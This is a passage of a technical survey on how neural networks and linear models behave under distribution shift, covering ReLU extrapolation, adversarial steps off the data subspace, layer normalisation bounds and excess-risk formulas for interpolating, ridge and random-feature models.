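The scores of a radial basis function (RBF) network shrink to zero far from the training data, because they are weighted sums of the terms $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$, one for each training input $x_l$. Hein and colleagues prove that each of the $K$ classes gets a probability within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once the squared distance to the nearest training input reaches $\tfrac1\gamma\log\big(A/\log(1+K\varepsilon)\big)$, where $A$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With $\gamma=1$, $A=10$ and ten classes, all probabilities are between 9% and 11% at any distance above 2.2. The growth in the ReLU theorem therefore comes from the architecture, and the proof of that theorem does not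 depend on the network being trained.

Images have bounded pixel values, so the ReLU theorem does not directly apply to them. To test how far away the effect begins, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range, and the classifier was still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of them. But clipping changes an image's direction. At a factor of 8.1, it sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, leaving a nearly white picture.

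The same networks were less confident on unfamiliar images when the input vectors had ordinary lengths. The MNIST network's mean confidence was 99.1% on test digits, 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 46.3% on smoothed noise. A network can therefore be less confident on an unfamiliar dataset and still become more confident as an input moves outward along a ray.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on worst-case changes to those images. The median factor rose to $3\times10^{15}$ on MNIST, which is too large to reach in practice, but it rose only from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

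### Linear growth can be correct

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) work out how soon the output becomes linear. They study two-layer ReLU networks trained on squared loss in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Networks in this regime are infinitely wide, start from suitably scaled random weights and train by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. Each weight changes so little that the network is effectively linear in its weights, and training is equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel.

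The theorem states that, along a ray of inputs $tv$ in direction $v$, the slope of the output approaches a constant $\beta_v$ as $t$ grows, with an error that shrinks at a rate of $1/t$. The bias may explain this rate, because it acts like an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, and the direction of $(tv,1)$ approaches that of $(v,0)$ at the same rate. For a unit vector $v$, the angle between them is 5.7 degrees at $t=10$ and 0.6 degrees at $t=100$. In experiments on finite networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) above 0.99.

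Linear extrapolation is inaccurate for most nonlinear targets. Suppose a network has learned $t^2$ for lengths $t$ up to 1 and continues in a straight line with slope 2, the target's slope at $t=1$. At $t=10$ it predicts 19 instead of 100. The networks of Xu and colleagues failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

With a linear target $\beta\cdot x$, the network's output should grow with the input, and a bounded output would be wrong on inputs far enough from the origin. Xu and colleagues prove that a network in the NTK regime learns the target everywhere from $2d$ examples if these are $d$ perpendicular inputs and their negatives. If the examples are random, the network converges to the target as their number grows, as long as the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that reaches every direction from the origin.

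Negative training inputs matter because the network uses ReLU activations, written $\sigma$ here. In one dimension, a bias-free network computes $a\,\sigma(x)+b\,\sigma(-x)$. Training on positive inputs with the target $3x$ sets $a=3$ but leaves $b$ unchanged, because the neurons that determine $b$ are inactive on those inputs. A linear model would learn the target from one such example. In the paper's experiments, errors were much larger when some input coordinates were always positive in the training data, or when one was constant.

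The theorem shows that any growth is asymptotically linear, with a slope $\beta_v$ that depends on the training data and the direction. It allows $\beta_v=0$, so it does not by itself prove growth in a particular direction.

### Directions that the training data never use

A shifted input can also cause errors without having a much larger norm than the training inputs. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) assumes that all training inputs lie in a linear subspace $P$ of dimension $d-\ell$, which leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions unused. The network is $f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$. Each $w_i$ starts as a Gaussian vector with variance $1/d$ per coordinate. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm1/\sqrt m$ with random signs, and gradient descent on the logistic loss trains only the $w_i$.

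The gradient of the loss on example $j$ with respect to $w_i$ is

$$\mathcal L'\big(y_jf(x_j)\big)\,y_j\,u_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot x_j>0]\;x_j.$$

The gradient for $w_i$ from training input $x_j$ is a multiple of $x_j$, so it lies in $P$. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ therefore gets no gradient and stays at its random initial value throughout training.

These leftover weights have no effect on inputs in $P$, but they make the output sensitive to steps out of it. Let $k$ of the $m$ neurons be active at a point $x_0$ in $P$. The perpendicular part of the output's gradient is the sum of $k$ independent Gaussian vectors, each multiplied by $\pm1/\sqrt m$, so its expected squared length is $k\ell/md$. Melamed and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ the length is at least

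$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

The lower bound and the typical value depend only on the fraction of active neurons $k/m$ and the fraction of unused directions $\ell/d$. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the directions are unused, the lower bound is 0.47 and the typical value is 0.67. If only 10% of the directions are unused, the lower bound falls to 0.16. The probability that the guarantee holds depends on $\ell$ itself, and is only about 6% for a single unused direction.

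### The step that reverses the prediction

A large gradient does not prove that the output can change sign, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a step in a specific direction, the sum of the leftover weights of all neurons with negative output weights minus the same sum for neurons with positive output weights. For a positive prediction, this step raises the input to every neuron with a negative output weight and does not raise the input to any neuron with a positive one. The opposite step works for a negative prediction, so the same direction, up to sign, works for every input in $P$.

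Let $k'$ be the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current prediction. With high probability the step reverses the prediction, and its length is at most

$$8\sqrt2\;|f(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell}.$$

For example, take $d=100{,}000$, $\ell=90{,}000$, $m=100$ and $k'=25$, and let the inputs have length $\sqrt d\approx316$. If the output is 1, the step's length is at most 48, or 15% of the input's length. If the output is 5, the limit is 75%, which is not a small change.

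The limit is probably far higher than it needs to be. A first-order estimate that assumes half the neurons are active, and ignores any that switch on or off, gives a length of about 1.5 per unit of output, roughly a thirtieth of the limit. Any step perpendicular to $P$ must have a length of at least 1.02 per unit of output, because the output changes by at most the step's length times the spectral norm of the leftover weights, which is about 0.98 here.

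The theorem also requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$. With 784 input dimensions, this condition allows at most three hidden neurons. For 100 neurons, it requires about 64,000 unused directions. A network that meets this condition can still have far more weights than training examples, but it must be narrow compared with its input. Melamed and colleagues attribute the condition to their method of proof, and the lower bound on the gradient holds without it.

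The step is also very unusual. In the 100,000-dimensional example, a perpendicular step of length 100 changes the output by about 67 to first order if it follows the gradient, but by only about 0.2 if its direction is random. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against every small shift, but still allows the average change under random small shifts to be small. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' measurements, in which adversarial inputs were the exception.

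### Leftover weights and the rank-one limit

The proofs that training favours low-rank weight matrices describe the limit of long training, so they are consistent with leftover initial weights that form a random matrix with no dominant direction. At a KKT point of the margin problem, each first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it has no component perpendicular to $P$. Gradient flow approaches this state only because the trained weights outgrow the leftover ones, as they do in deep linear networks.

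A rough calculation suggests how slow this is. In the same 100-neuron network, suppose that a tenth of each input's length lies along a direction that separates the classes. A rank-one change of spectral norm 0.63 to the weight matrix then gives margins of about 10 and a loss near $5\times10^{-5}$, but the norm ratio $r$ is still about 8. If training only enlarges this rank-one part, $r$ falls to 1.35 when the margins reach about 170 and the loss is around $10^{-75}$.

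Smaller initial weights remove the problem with much less computation. If the initial standard deviation is $\beta$, Melamed and colleagues show that the perpendicular gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ with high probability. Reducing $\beta$ from $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(d\sqrt2)$ brings this bound below $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.003 in the example. $L_2$ regularisation also shrinks the leftover weights, as weight decay does in linear networks. If it shrinks them by 0.01% per step, the same reduction takes about 61,000 steps.

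Experiments on three-layer networks tested the first remedy, smaller initial weights, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions and points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by a larger factor increased how far an attack had to move an input outside the data subspace. It had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, where training sets the weights.

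Real images only approximately fit the assumption. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 principal directions carry 95% of the variance, and the other directions still supply a weak gradient. Melamed and colleagues leave open what happens when the data lie on a curved surface.

### How one layer norm bounds the output

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If it follows a bias-free first layer, multiplying the input by $\alpha$ doesn't change the output, so the scaling law $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$ becomes $f(\alpha x)=f(x)$.

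More generally, the normalised values of a layer of width $n_h$ form a vector of length $\sqrt{n_h}$. If every path from input to output passes through that layer, applying the trivial bound to the later layers gives $|f(x)|\le\sqrt{n_h}\prod\|W_i\|$, plus a constant if they have biases. This holds for any fixed weights and inputs of any length, but the size of the bound depends on how large training makes the later weights.

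Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, replace that dependence with one on the training data. They study infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on squared loss. The kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at $x$ and at $x'$. Averaged over random initialisations, the trained output is

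$$\mathbb E f(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y,$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs and $y$ their labels. With a single training example this is $y_1\Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$, which is enough to show the difference. Without layer norm, the ReLU kernel $\Theta(\alpha x_1,x_1)$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is large, so the output does too.

When a layer norm directly follows the first layer, the kernel depends only on a modified cosine between the two inputs. In this cosine, the bias adds a constant to the inner product and to both squared lengths. If the input and the bias contribute equally at $\alpha=1$, the cosine between $x_1$ and $\alpha x_1$ is 1 at $\alpha=1$, 0.77 at $\alpha=10$, and approaches 0.71 as $\alpha$ grows. It never exceeds 1, and the average output never exceeds $|y_1|$ in absolute value.

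For larger training sets, Ziomek and colleagues prove that a layer norm anywhere in the network keeps $\Theta(x,x)$ below a constant $C$. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta(X,X)$, which they assume to be positive. Kernel regression picks the fitting function with the smallest norm, as the kernel measures it, and the square of this norm is $y^{\mathsf T}\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y$. The value at $x$ is at most the norm times $\sqrt{\Theta(x,x)}$, so for $n$ examples

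$$|\mathbb E f(x)|\;\le\;\max_i|y_i|\,\sqrt{\frac{nC}{\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

The paper gives a different bound, $n\sqrt{C\max|y_i|/\lambda_{\min}}$, which cannot be right because doubling all labels doubles the output but raises this expression by only 41%. With one example labelled 4 and a layer norm after the first layer, the paper's bound is 2, but the average trained output on that example is 4. The error does not affect the main conclusion that the output is bounded.

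The corrected bound is finite but very loose. Since $\lambda_{\min}$ is at most $C$, the bound is at least $\sqrt n$ times the largest label, or 200 times for 40,000 examples.

According to the theorem, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs in networks without layer norm. The proof uses inputs whose pairwise cosines are all positive. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that such inputs are very unlikely in high dimensions, which might explain why Kang and colleagues saw predictions approach a constant. That is true of random vectors centred on zero, but raw pixel values are never negative, so the cosine between two images can't be negative either. Even two independent images of uniform noise have a cosine of about 0.75.

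Layer norm gives no common bound over all networks that minimise the training loss. A large bias before the layer norm can make the standard deviation it divides by almost constant over a wide range of inputs, so that the layer norm barely changes the signal there. Each such network has a bounded output, but the bound can be arbitrarily large because the range can be arbitrarily wide. The guarantee therefore depends on which of these networks training finds.

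### Finite networks with and without layer norm

Ziomek and colleagues first trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on a sine, a line and a parabola. Without layer norm, the predictions continued the trend at the edge of the data. With one layer norm in either position, they levelled off, which is wrong for the line.

The networks in the protein experiment predicted a measure of structural similarity from nine physical and chemical features. The dataset had 45,730 examples. The training set contained proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the OOD test used larger ones. On the larger proteins, $R^2$ was 0.31 without layer norm and 0.50 with it, whether it came before one hidden layer or both. The squared error was therefore about 28% lower with layer norm. On proteins in the training size range, $R^2$ was between 0.58 and 0.60 for all the networks.

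XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.61 on proteins of the sizes seen in training but only 0.27 on the larger proteins. A fixed set of trees can output only finitely many values, so its predictions are bounded too. Boundedness alone therefore does not explain why layer norm did better.

The age-estimation experiment used more than 20,000 face photographs, with features from a frozen image network. Training used four ethnicity labels, and testing used the remaining category, "Others". Over 250 runs, the mean $R^2$ on that category was 0.47 with a layer norm before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with one before each hidden layer. Networks with a layer norm before only the second hidden layer did worse, and those without layer norm did worst. These results fit the idea that layer norm helps, but a new category of faces need not produce longer feature vectors, so the theorem gives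 little reason to expect the gain.

### Comparing the conditions

The table sets these results beside the repaired version of Kang and colleagues' bound.

| Result | Network and training | Shifted input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | ReLU, any weights without identical rows | Long, in almost any direction | Confidence tends to 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, NTK regime | Long, in any direction | Approaches a straight line |
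| Melamed and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, narrow, standard initial weights | Training subspace plus a chosen perpendicular step | Sign reverses |
| Ziomek and colleagues | Layer norm, NTK regime | Any | Average stays bounded |
| Kang and colleagues, repaired | Bias-free ReLU, one layer near rank one | Length at most 1, features mostly off the dominant direction | Small on average |

The theorems differ more by training regime than the table suggests. In the NTK regime, the hidden matrices keep nearly the same singular values they had at random initialisation. A square Gaussian matrix of width $m$ has a norm ratio of about $\sqrt m/2$, which is 5.7 at width 128. The low-rank structure underlying the split bound never develops in this regime, so the kernel theorems are not evidence for or against what happens in networks where it does.

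Limiting the input length stops the growth along rays, but it barely restricts the perpendicular step. In the example with inputs of length 316, a step of length 48 makes the input only 1.1% longer. Layer norm limits the size of the output, but a bounded output can still have the wrong sign. Small initial weights and weight decay address the perpendicular step, but a bias-free ReLU network trained with them still satisfies $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$, so its output can still grow along rays.

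## Exact error results in linear and random-feature models

The theorems so far mostly bound the size of a network's output. In linear regression we can calculate the error itself, because the same linear rule generates all the labels and the shift affects the error only through the covariance of the test inputs. Nearly the same calculation works for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights.

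### Errors in the weights and the test covariance

Let the labels be $y=\beta^*\cdot x+\epsilon$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $e=\hat\beta-\beta^*$ be the error in the learned weights. The excess risk on the shifted inputs is

$$\mathbb E(e\cdot x)^2 = e^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_{\text{test}}\,e,\qquad \Sigma_{\text{test}}=\mathbb E[xx^{\mathsf T}].$$

If $e=(0.1,1)$, the excess risk is 0.011 when $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.001)$ and 0.11 when it is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.1)$. The model is the same in both cases, but the second set of inputs varies more in the direction where its weights are most wrong. Shifting every zero-mean input by a fixed vector $a$ adds $(e\cdot a)^2$ to the excess risk. As a baseline, a model that always outputs zero has excess risk $\beta^{*\mathsf T}\Sigma_{\text{test}}\beta^*$.

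Training tends to leave the largest errors in the directions where the training inputs vary least. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the training inputs along their $i$-th principal direction, and $t_i$ the variance of the test inputs along that same direction. For ordinary least squares with $n$ Gaussian examples in $d<n-1$ dimensions, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, give the average excess risk as

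$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{t_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

With 103 examples, two dimensions, $\sigma^2=1$ and training variances of 1 and 0.001, the expected excess error is 0.02 without a shift. If the second variance rises to 0.1 at test time, the expected excess error rises to 1.01.

### How a model can fit noise harmlessly

An overparameterised linear model has more dimensions than training examples. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly, called the minimum-norm interpolator. This interpolator also fits the label noise, and the overfitting is called benign if the excess risk still tends to zero as the training set grows.

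This requires a particular spectrum. There must be a few major directions, $k$ of them, with large variance, and very many minor directions with small variance. Let $S_k=\sum_{j>k}\lambda_j$ be the total variance in the minor directions. Two quantities, both called effective ranks, measure how evenly it is spread:

$$\frac{S_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_k=\frac{S_k^2}{\sum_{j>k}\lambda_j^2}.$$

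Both equal 10,000 for 10,000 equal minor variances, and both are close to 1 if a single direction holds nearly all the variance.

When the effective ranks are much larger than $n$, the minor parts $x_i'$ of the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each has squared length close to $S_k$. To fit the noise $\epsilon_i$ on example $i$, the interpolator can therefore add $\epsilon_i x_i'/S_k$ to its weights, which changes the output on that example by $\epsilon_i$ and hardly affects the others. On a new input with minor part $x'$, these additions contribute $\sum_i\epsilon_i(x_i'\cdot x')/S_k$. The mean square of $x_i'\cdot x'$ is $\sum_{j>k}\lambda_jt_j$. Adding the usual least-squares error in the major directions gives, up to constant factors, the part of the excess risk that comes from label noise:

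$$V\;\approx\;\sigma^2\left(\frac1n\sum_{i\le k}\frac{t_i}{\lambda_i}\;+\;\frac{n}{S_k^2}\sum_{j>k}\lambda_jt_j\right).$$

Without a shift this is $\sigma^2(k/n+n/R_k)$, which tends to zero if $k\ll n\ll R_k$.

For example, suppose there are 100 training examples with $\sigma^2=1$, and 10,000 equal minor directions with a total variance of 1. The second term is then 0.01 times the total test variance in the minor directions. This holds whether the test inputs spread that variance evenly or put it all in one direction, as long as the direction is independent of the training sample. If a test variance of 1 instead lies along the direction in which the model has memorised noise, the error is 100 rather than 0.01, which is the linear version of the gap between a random step and an adversarial one.

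Even when fitting the noise is harmless, the interpolator still has a bias, because the minor directions act like a ridge penalty of size $S_k$. This penalty slightly shrinks the weights in the major directions and removes nearly all of the target's weight in the minor ones. Losing a weight of 1 in a minor direction with training variance 0.0001 adds only about 0.0001 to the error on inputs from the training distribution, but adds about 1 if the test variance there is 1.

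### Shifts that lower the error

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, prove upper and lower bounds that match the formula for $V$ up to constants. They assume that the training and test covariances have the same principal directions, so the shift only rescales the variance along each one. Their simplest case multiplies every major variance by $\alpha$ and every minor variance by $\beta$, which gives

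$$V_{\text{OOD}}\approx\sigma^2\left(\alpha\,\frac kn+\beta\,\frac n{R_k}\right).$$

If both factors are above 1, the noise error rises, and if both are below 1, it falls. If one is above 1 and the other below, the outcome depends on the number of minor directions. For example, with $k=10$, $n=100$, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=0.1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and constants set to 1, the shift lowers the error from 0.60 to 0.25 when there are 200 equal minor directions, but raises it from 0.11 to 0.20 when there are 10,000. The two effects cancel at 900. With 200, the error falls even though the variance in the major directions doubles, because most of the original error came from the minor directions.

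Simulations with these multipliers, 60 examples and ten major directions showed such a reversal as the input dimension grew. The paper calls the regime before the crossover mildly overparameterised and the one after it severely overparameterised. A larger $R_k$ also allows a larger $\beta$, since the noise error still vanishes if $\beta$ grows more slowly than $R_k/n$. The allowable $\alpha$ is limited by $n/k$, and adding minor directions does not raise that limit.

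Mallinar and colleagues then fitted linear interpolators to a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where neither the linear rule nor the shared principal directions hold exactly. Blurring the test images reduced their variance and lowered the error. Adding pixel noise raised the variance in the minor directions and raised the error. With both filters together, which corresponds to $\alpha<1$ and $\beta>1$, a model trained on 500 images did better on the corrupted images than on clean ones, whereas with 2,000 images the added noise hurt. More data made the model less overparameterised relative to its 3,072 input dimensions, and so more exposed to what happens in the minor ones. (One sentence in the paper exchanges the labels "mild" and "severe" for these two sample sizes, but the definitions and the figure's caption agree with this reading.)

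### Ridge regression and principal-component regression

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the two covariances share their principal directions. Its upper bound on the noise error holds for any fixed test covariance and has the same form as $V$, except that any ridge penalty is added to $S_k$. The training inputs must be sub-Gaussian and their minor directions must have an effective rank above $n$, but the test inputs need only have finite second moments. The required sample size lies between order $k$ and order $k^3$, depending on how strongly the shift changes the major directions.

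Their bias bound needs a correction. It multiplies the entire in-distribution bias by

$$\|\mathcal T\|+\frac{n\,\|\Sigma_{\text{test,minor}}\|}{S_k},$$

where $\|\mathcal T\|$ is the largest factor by which the shift increases the variance along any major direction. This is the right form if the target has no weight in the minor directions. Otherwise it can be far too small. Take 100 examples, a million equal minor directions with total variance 1, and a target with weight 1 on one of them. If the test variance in that direction is 1, the interpolator misses nearly all of that weight and its error is close to 1, but the printed bound is about 0.0001 times a constant. Adding more minor directions shrinks the bound further and leaves the error where it was. The lower bound by Mallinar and colleagues includes the missing term, $\sum_{j>k}t_j\beta_j^{*2}$. The simulations by Tang and colleagues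 all put the target entirely in the major directions, so they could not expose the problem.

In the first set of simulations, the test covariance amplified the major or the minor variances by factors of 5, 25 and 100. The excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator rose with the factor but fell roughly as $1/n$ in every case.

A larger shift in the minor directions breaks this rate. Suppose the training inputs have $k$ major directions of variance 1 and about $\sqrt n$ minor ones of variance about $1/\sqrt n$, while the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction. Tang and colleagues prove that ridge regression then has an excess risk of at least order $1/\sqrt n$, whatever its penalty. A rough calculation explains the rate. With penalty $\mu$ and a target of length 1 in the major directions, the main terms are

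$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{(\sqrt n+\mu)^2}+\left(\frac{\mu}{n+\mu}\right)^2.$$

The first term is noise the model has fitted in the minor directions, and it stays at a constant size when the penalty is small. The second term is shrinkage of the true signal. They balance at $\mu\approx n^{3/4}$, where both are of order $1/\sqrt n$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the best penalty is about 1,000 and the sum is 0.017.

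(The paper compares this with an in-distribution rate of $1/n$ at $\mu=\sqrt n$. Its own corollary gives that rate only for test inputs with no variance at all in the minor directions. For inputs from the training distribution, the noise term at that penalty is still of order $1/\sqrt n$.)

Principal-component regression avoids the trade-off. It estimates the top $k$ directions from half of the data, then runs least squares on the other half using only those directions. The weights outside the estimated subspace are exactly zero, so test variance there does little harm. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the estimated and true subspaces, the excess risk is at most of order

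$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i\le k}\frac{t_i}{\lambda_i}+\|\beta^*\|^2\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_k}\right)^2\|\Sigma_{\text{test}}\|\,\Delta^2.$$

In this example, both $\Delta^2$ and the whole bound are of order $1/n$. With $k=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the first term is 0.001. In simulations, the excess risk fell as $n^{-0.99}$ for principal-component regression and as $n^{-0.48}$ for ridge regression with the best of four penalties.

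The comparison depends on the assumption that the target has no weight in the minor directions. If it had a weight of 0.1 on one of them, principal-component regression would keep an error of about 0.01 in that direction at every sample size. The training data can show which directions are major but contain little information about whether the labels depend on the minor ones.

### Ordering shifts by harm in random-feature models

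Tripuraneni and colleagues instead assume that the target's weights are random and equally large on average in every direction, so a shift towards the minor directions always exposes part of the target that the model has not learned. Their model has a random first layer of width $m$ and a trained output layer. They compute its exact test error for Gaussian inputs in the limit where $n$, $d$ and $m$ grow in proportion.

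They call one shift harder than another if it moves variance from directions with large training variance to directions with small training variance. Formally, the ratio of the easier shift's $t_i$ to the harder shift's $t_i$ must never decrease as $\lambda_i$ grows. The main theorem also requires the test inputs to have the same total variance as the training inputs, which standardising the data achieves. Under these conditions, the harder shift has at least as large a bias. Its total error is also at least as large if $\sigma^2$ is at most $\omega$, a constant that measures the nonlinearity of the activation. For ReLU and inputs of average variance 1, $\omega=1-2/\pi\approx0.36$. With noisier labels, the harder shift can have the smaller total error.

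Many pairs of shifts are not comparable in this sense. The paper gives an example of two such shifts, where the first harms narrow models more than the second does but harms wide models less.

For models without a ridge penalty and with more features than examples, the error on shifted inputs is an exact linear function of the error on training-distribution inputs as the width changes. The reason is simple once the formula is rearranged. Define

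$$J_{\text{test}}=\frac1d\sum_i\frac{t_i}{1+\lambda_i/\kappa},\qquad J_{\text{train}}=\frac1d\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac dn\,(\omega+J_{\text{train}}).$$

Here $\kappa$ acts as a ridge penalty, which the nonlinearity supplies even when nobody adds one. Width enters the in-distribution error through a single term, $\frac{n}{m-n}(\sigma^2+J_{\text{train}})$. On shifted inputs the same term appears, multiplied by

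$$\text{slope}=\frac{\omega+J_{\text{test}}}{\omega+J_{\text{train}}}.$$

Everything else in the two errors stays constant as the width changes, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. The slope is at least 1 when the shift is harder than no shift and at most 1 when it is easier.

The table applies these formulas to one of the paper's test cases. A quarter of the input directions have training variance 3, and the rest have 1/3. There are twice as many examples as dimensions, and $\sigma^2=0.01$. The harder shift changes the variances to 0.4 and 1.2, and the easier one to 3.6 and 0.13. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1 in every column.

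| Features per example | No shift | Harder shift | Easier shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.479 | 0.205 |
| 11 | 0.091 | 0.242 | 0.057 |
| Unlimited | 0.073 | 0.215 | 0.040 |

The slopes are 1.44 and 0.90. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare this pattern with the accuracies of trained ImageNet classifiers, where the slope was 1.37 on greyscale images and 0.95 on images whose labels human annotators agreed on. The resemblance is encouraging but qualitative, since the theorem is about squared error in random-feature models.

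The paper proves that the gap between shifted and unshifted error never grows with width in this regime, and therefore describes wider models as more robust. In the table, the gap for the harder shift falls from 0.223 to 0.142 as width increases, though most of the gap remains even at unlimited width. Measured by the ratio of the two errors, however, wider models are less robust. The ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.9 because extra width removes a larger share of the unshifted error than of the shifted error.

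Results derived for Gaussian inputs may hold approximately for other inputs. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) tested related formulas for ridge regression on principal components of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The formulas predicted the shape of the risk curve, but with slightly larger deviations than for Gaussian inputs, especially under weak regularisation. However, the labels still came from a linear model, and the shift was in the target, not the inputs.

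### An additive shift that leaves a constant error

*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also studies extra width, but under a different kind of shift. Each test input is $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$, and its label comes from applying the same nonlinear rule as in training to $x+\delta$. The variance of $\delta$ can be comparable to that of $x$, and along each minor direction it can be up to $\tau$ times the training inputs' largest variance in any minor direction. The paper measures the worst excess risk over all such shifts for a random-feature ReLU model that fits its training data exactly.

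Under benign-overfitting conditions, the in-distribution excess risk tends to zero as $n$ grows. The OOD excess risk does not, because it is at least of order

$$\sigma^2\tau\left(\frac dm+s\right),$$

where $s$ is the share of the training inputs' variance that lies in the minor directions.

This seems to contradict the linear results, in which the noise error can vanish under a shift. The difference is due to the size of the shift. If $\delta$ has variance $\tau\lambda_{k+1}$ in every minor direction, the second term in $V$ grows by $\sigma^2\tau\,n\lambda_{k+1}/S_k$, which stays constant only if the effective rank $S_k/\lambda_{k+1}$ is comparable to $n$. One of Hao and colleagues' two example spectra, $\lambda_i=i^{-5/6}$ with $d=n^5$, meets this condition. The other has one variance of 1 and nearly equal minor variances, so its effective rank is of order $n^5$ and the linear calculation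 gives a vanishing error. The constant lower bound therefore probably needs a further condition on the spectrum.

An upper bound of order

$$\tau\,\mathbb E\|\nabla g(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\tau\left(\frac dm+1+s\right),$$

where $g$ is the true rule, supports the claim that width helps. The theory requires $m\ge d$, so $d/m$ starts at 1 at most. Widening the model without limit then removes at most half of this bound, and much less if the gradient term is large. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are unspecified and may differ, so the theorem does not strictly prove that a wider model has a lower OOD risk. It shows that one term in each bound shrinks.

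The result for ensembles is firmer. Averaging the outputs of $K$ models with independent random features lowers the OOD excess risk by at least a share

$$C\left(1-\frac1K\right)\frac{\sigma^2\tau\,d/m}{\text{upper bound above}}$$

for some constant $C$. With $m=d$, $s=1$ and a negligible gradient, two models gain at least $C/6$ and a very large ensemble gains $C/3$. At ten times the width, two models gain only $C/42$. Ensembling and width reduce the same source of error, the randomness of the features, so a wide model has little left to gain from averaging. Neither removes the error due to noise in the training labels, which all the models share.

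The simulations show the predicted pattern, but under conditions far from the theorem's. They used 40 examples in 40 dimensions, whereas the theorem requires $d\ge n^4$, or 2.56 million dimensions for 40 examples. The shift had variance 4, while the input variances were at most 1. The label noise variance $\sigma^2$ was only 0.000025, so much of the OOD loss probably came from bias instead of the noise terms that width reduces in the theorem.

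As evidence that real shifts have comparable variances, Hao and colleagues used a pretrained network to extract features from photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture. They divided the ordered eigenvalues of each domain's covariance by those for photographs and found large changes, particularly among the largest eigenvalues. These ratios don't measure rotation, so the relevant comparison uses the test variance $t_i$ along each training direction. For example, if the training covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.001)$ and the test covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(0.001,1)$, every ratio is 1, but the excess risk for $e=(0.1,1)$ rises from 0.011 to 1.00.

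### What changes when the first layer learns

*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that linear networks trained by gradient flow from small initial weights end close to the minimum-norm solution, so the formulas for the interpolator apply to them almost unchanged.

Unlike a random-feature model, a ReLU network with a trained first layer can learn directions that depend on the labels. According to *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025), when the inputs vary equally in all directions, a single gradient step aligns the first layer's top singular direction with the direction that determines the labels, and the network can then do much better than random features. This top singular direction is the dominant direction in the split bound, and the alignment gives a reason for it to be useful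 for predicting the labels.

Unequal input variances disrupt the alignment. For a linear target, the first step moves the weights roughly along $\mathbb E[yx]=\Sigma_{\text{train}}\beta^*$. With $\Sigma_{\text{train}}=\mathrm{diag}(1,0.01)$ and $\beta^*=(1,1)$, that direction is $(1,0.01)$, which gives almost no weight to the second input even though both inputs have the same coefficient in the target. If the second input varies more at test time, the learned direction misses most of that input's contribution to the labels. Early feature learning can therefore share the weakness of principal-component regression, at least until later steps correct it.

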